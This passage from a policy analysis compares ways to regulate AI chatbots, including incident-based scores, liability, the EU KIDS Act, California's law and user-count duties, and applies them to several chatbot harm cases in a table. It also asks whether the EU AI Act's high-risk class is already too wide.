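A score like this could raise a chatbot's ranking as evidence of harm accumulated, however its provider described it. But incident records don't show how much a system is used, so a count of past failures is a poor basis for estimating the likelihood of harm. Fake celebrity advertisements could score highly just because journalists find them easily. The adjustment for regulation also draws on the EU AI Act, so the score could partly reflect the tier it is meant to improve on.

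Companies would also have an incentive to manipulate the inputs. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* calls this "risk hacking" and warns that systems could end up in too low a class if providers choose their own methods. A score is probably more useful to a company deciding which fault to fix first than to a regulator assigning legal duties.

### Liability after harm

Liability requires no list of dangerous uses and costs a careful company little until somebody sues. It could also cover a broad range of harms. One California bill defines "covered harm" from a companion chatbot to include foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm to a child, and discrimination, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The chatbot must have been the proximate cause, meaning it contributed to the harm closely enough for the law to hold the company responsible.

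Causation is the hardest thing to prove in the chatbot cases. EPIC partly avoids this problem by letting people sue when a company breaks specific rules on privacy, data security or disclosure. These claims are easier to win, but they leave out much of what went wrong in the conversations.

### What each option would cover

The table applies the options to four cases. "Yes" means that duties relevant to the danger would have applied to the product, not that they would have prevented the harm.

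| Option | Garcia's son, 14 (Character.AI) | Adam Raine, 16 (ChatGPT) | Belgian man (Chai) | Fake celebrity advertisement | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III entry for companions | Yes | No | Yes | No | Full high-risk duties for every companion app |
| EU KIDS Act | Yes | Yes | Only if Chai had not checked his age | No | Age checks, design limits and risk assessments |
| California's law | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Notices and safeguards for minors |
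| Duties by number of users | Only if the app is large enough | Yes, once designated | Probably not | Yes, for the platform that shows it | Risk assessments by a few large companies |
| Incident-based scores | After similar cases | After similar cases | After similar cases | Yes, as records are plentiful | Depends on the score |
| Liability | Yes, if the family sues | Yes, if the family sues | Yes, if the family sues | Only if the victim can find someone to sue | Little before a lawsuit |

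The KIDS Act and California's law cover the chatbot deaths best, but neither covers fraud. Only duties based on a service's number of users apply to both ChatGPT and the fake advertisement before anyone is hurt, and they miss small apps. Combining rules for chatbots with duties for very large services would cover most of these cases without classifying every chatbot as high-risk.

### Is the high-risk class already too wide?

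Some critics want fewer duties rather than better-aimed ones. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly postponed the duties. A small company that gets at least an extra year to comply still has to pay for compliance, and it may decide not to build the product. If the product would have diagnosed a disease earlier or treated applicants more fairly than a tired manager would, the public loses that benefit, and incident databases don't record the loss.

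The evidence gives this argument some support, because concentration is only about 1 when calculated from appliedAI's count of business software. Some of the listed uses may therefore be no more dangerous than many unlisted ones. But lower estimates of the high-risk share give a concentration between 2 and 6, and counting hidden discrimination would raise it. The figures also can't show which uses to remove, because researchers have not published incident rates for each entry in Annex III.

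Most respondents to the Commission's consultation did not support removing any use. Article 7(3) would make removal difficult anyway, since a lack of recorded incidents would not by itself show that a use had become safe. It may be more practical to lower the cost by lightening the duties for uses where the evidence of harm stays weak even after the authorities have looked for it. The Commission can't do that convincingly before the reporting duties begin in December 2027. The postponement was meant to relieve companies, but it has also delayed the evidence that could justify permanently lighter duties.
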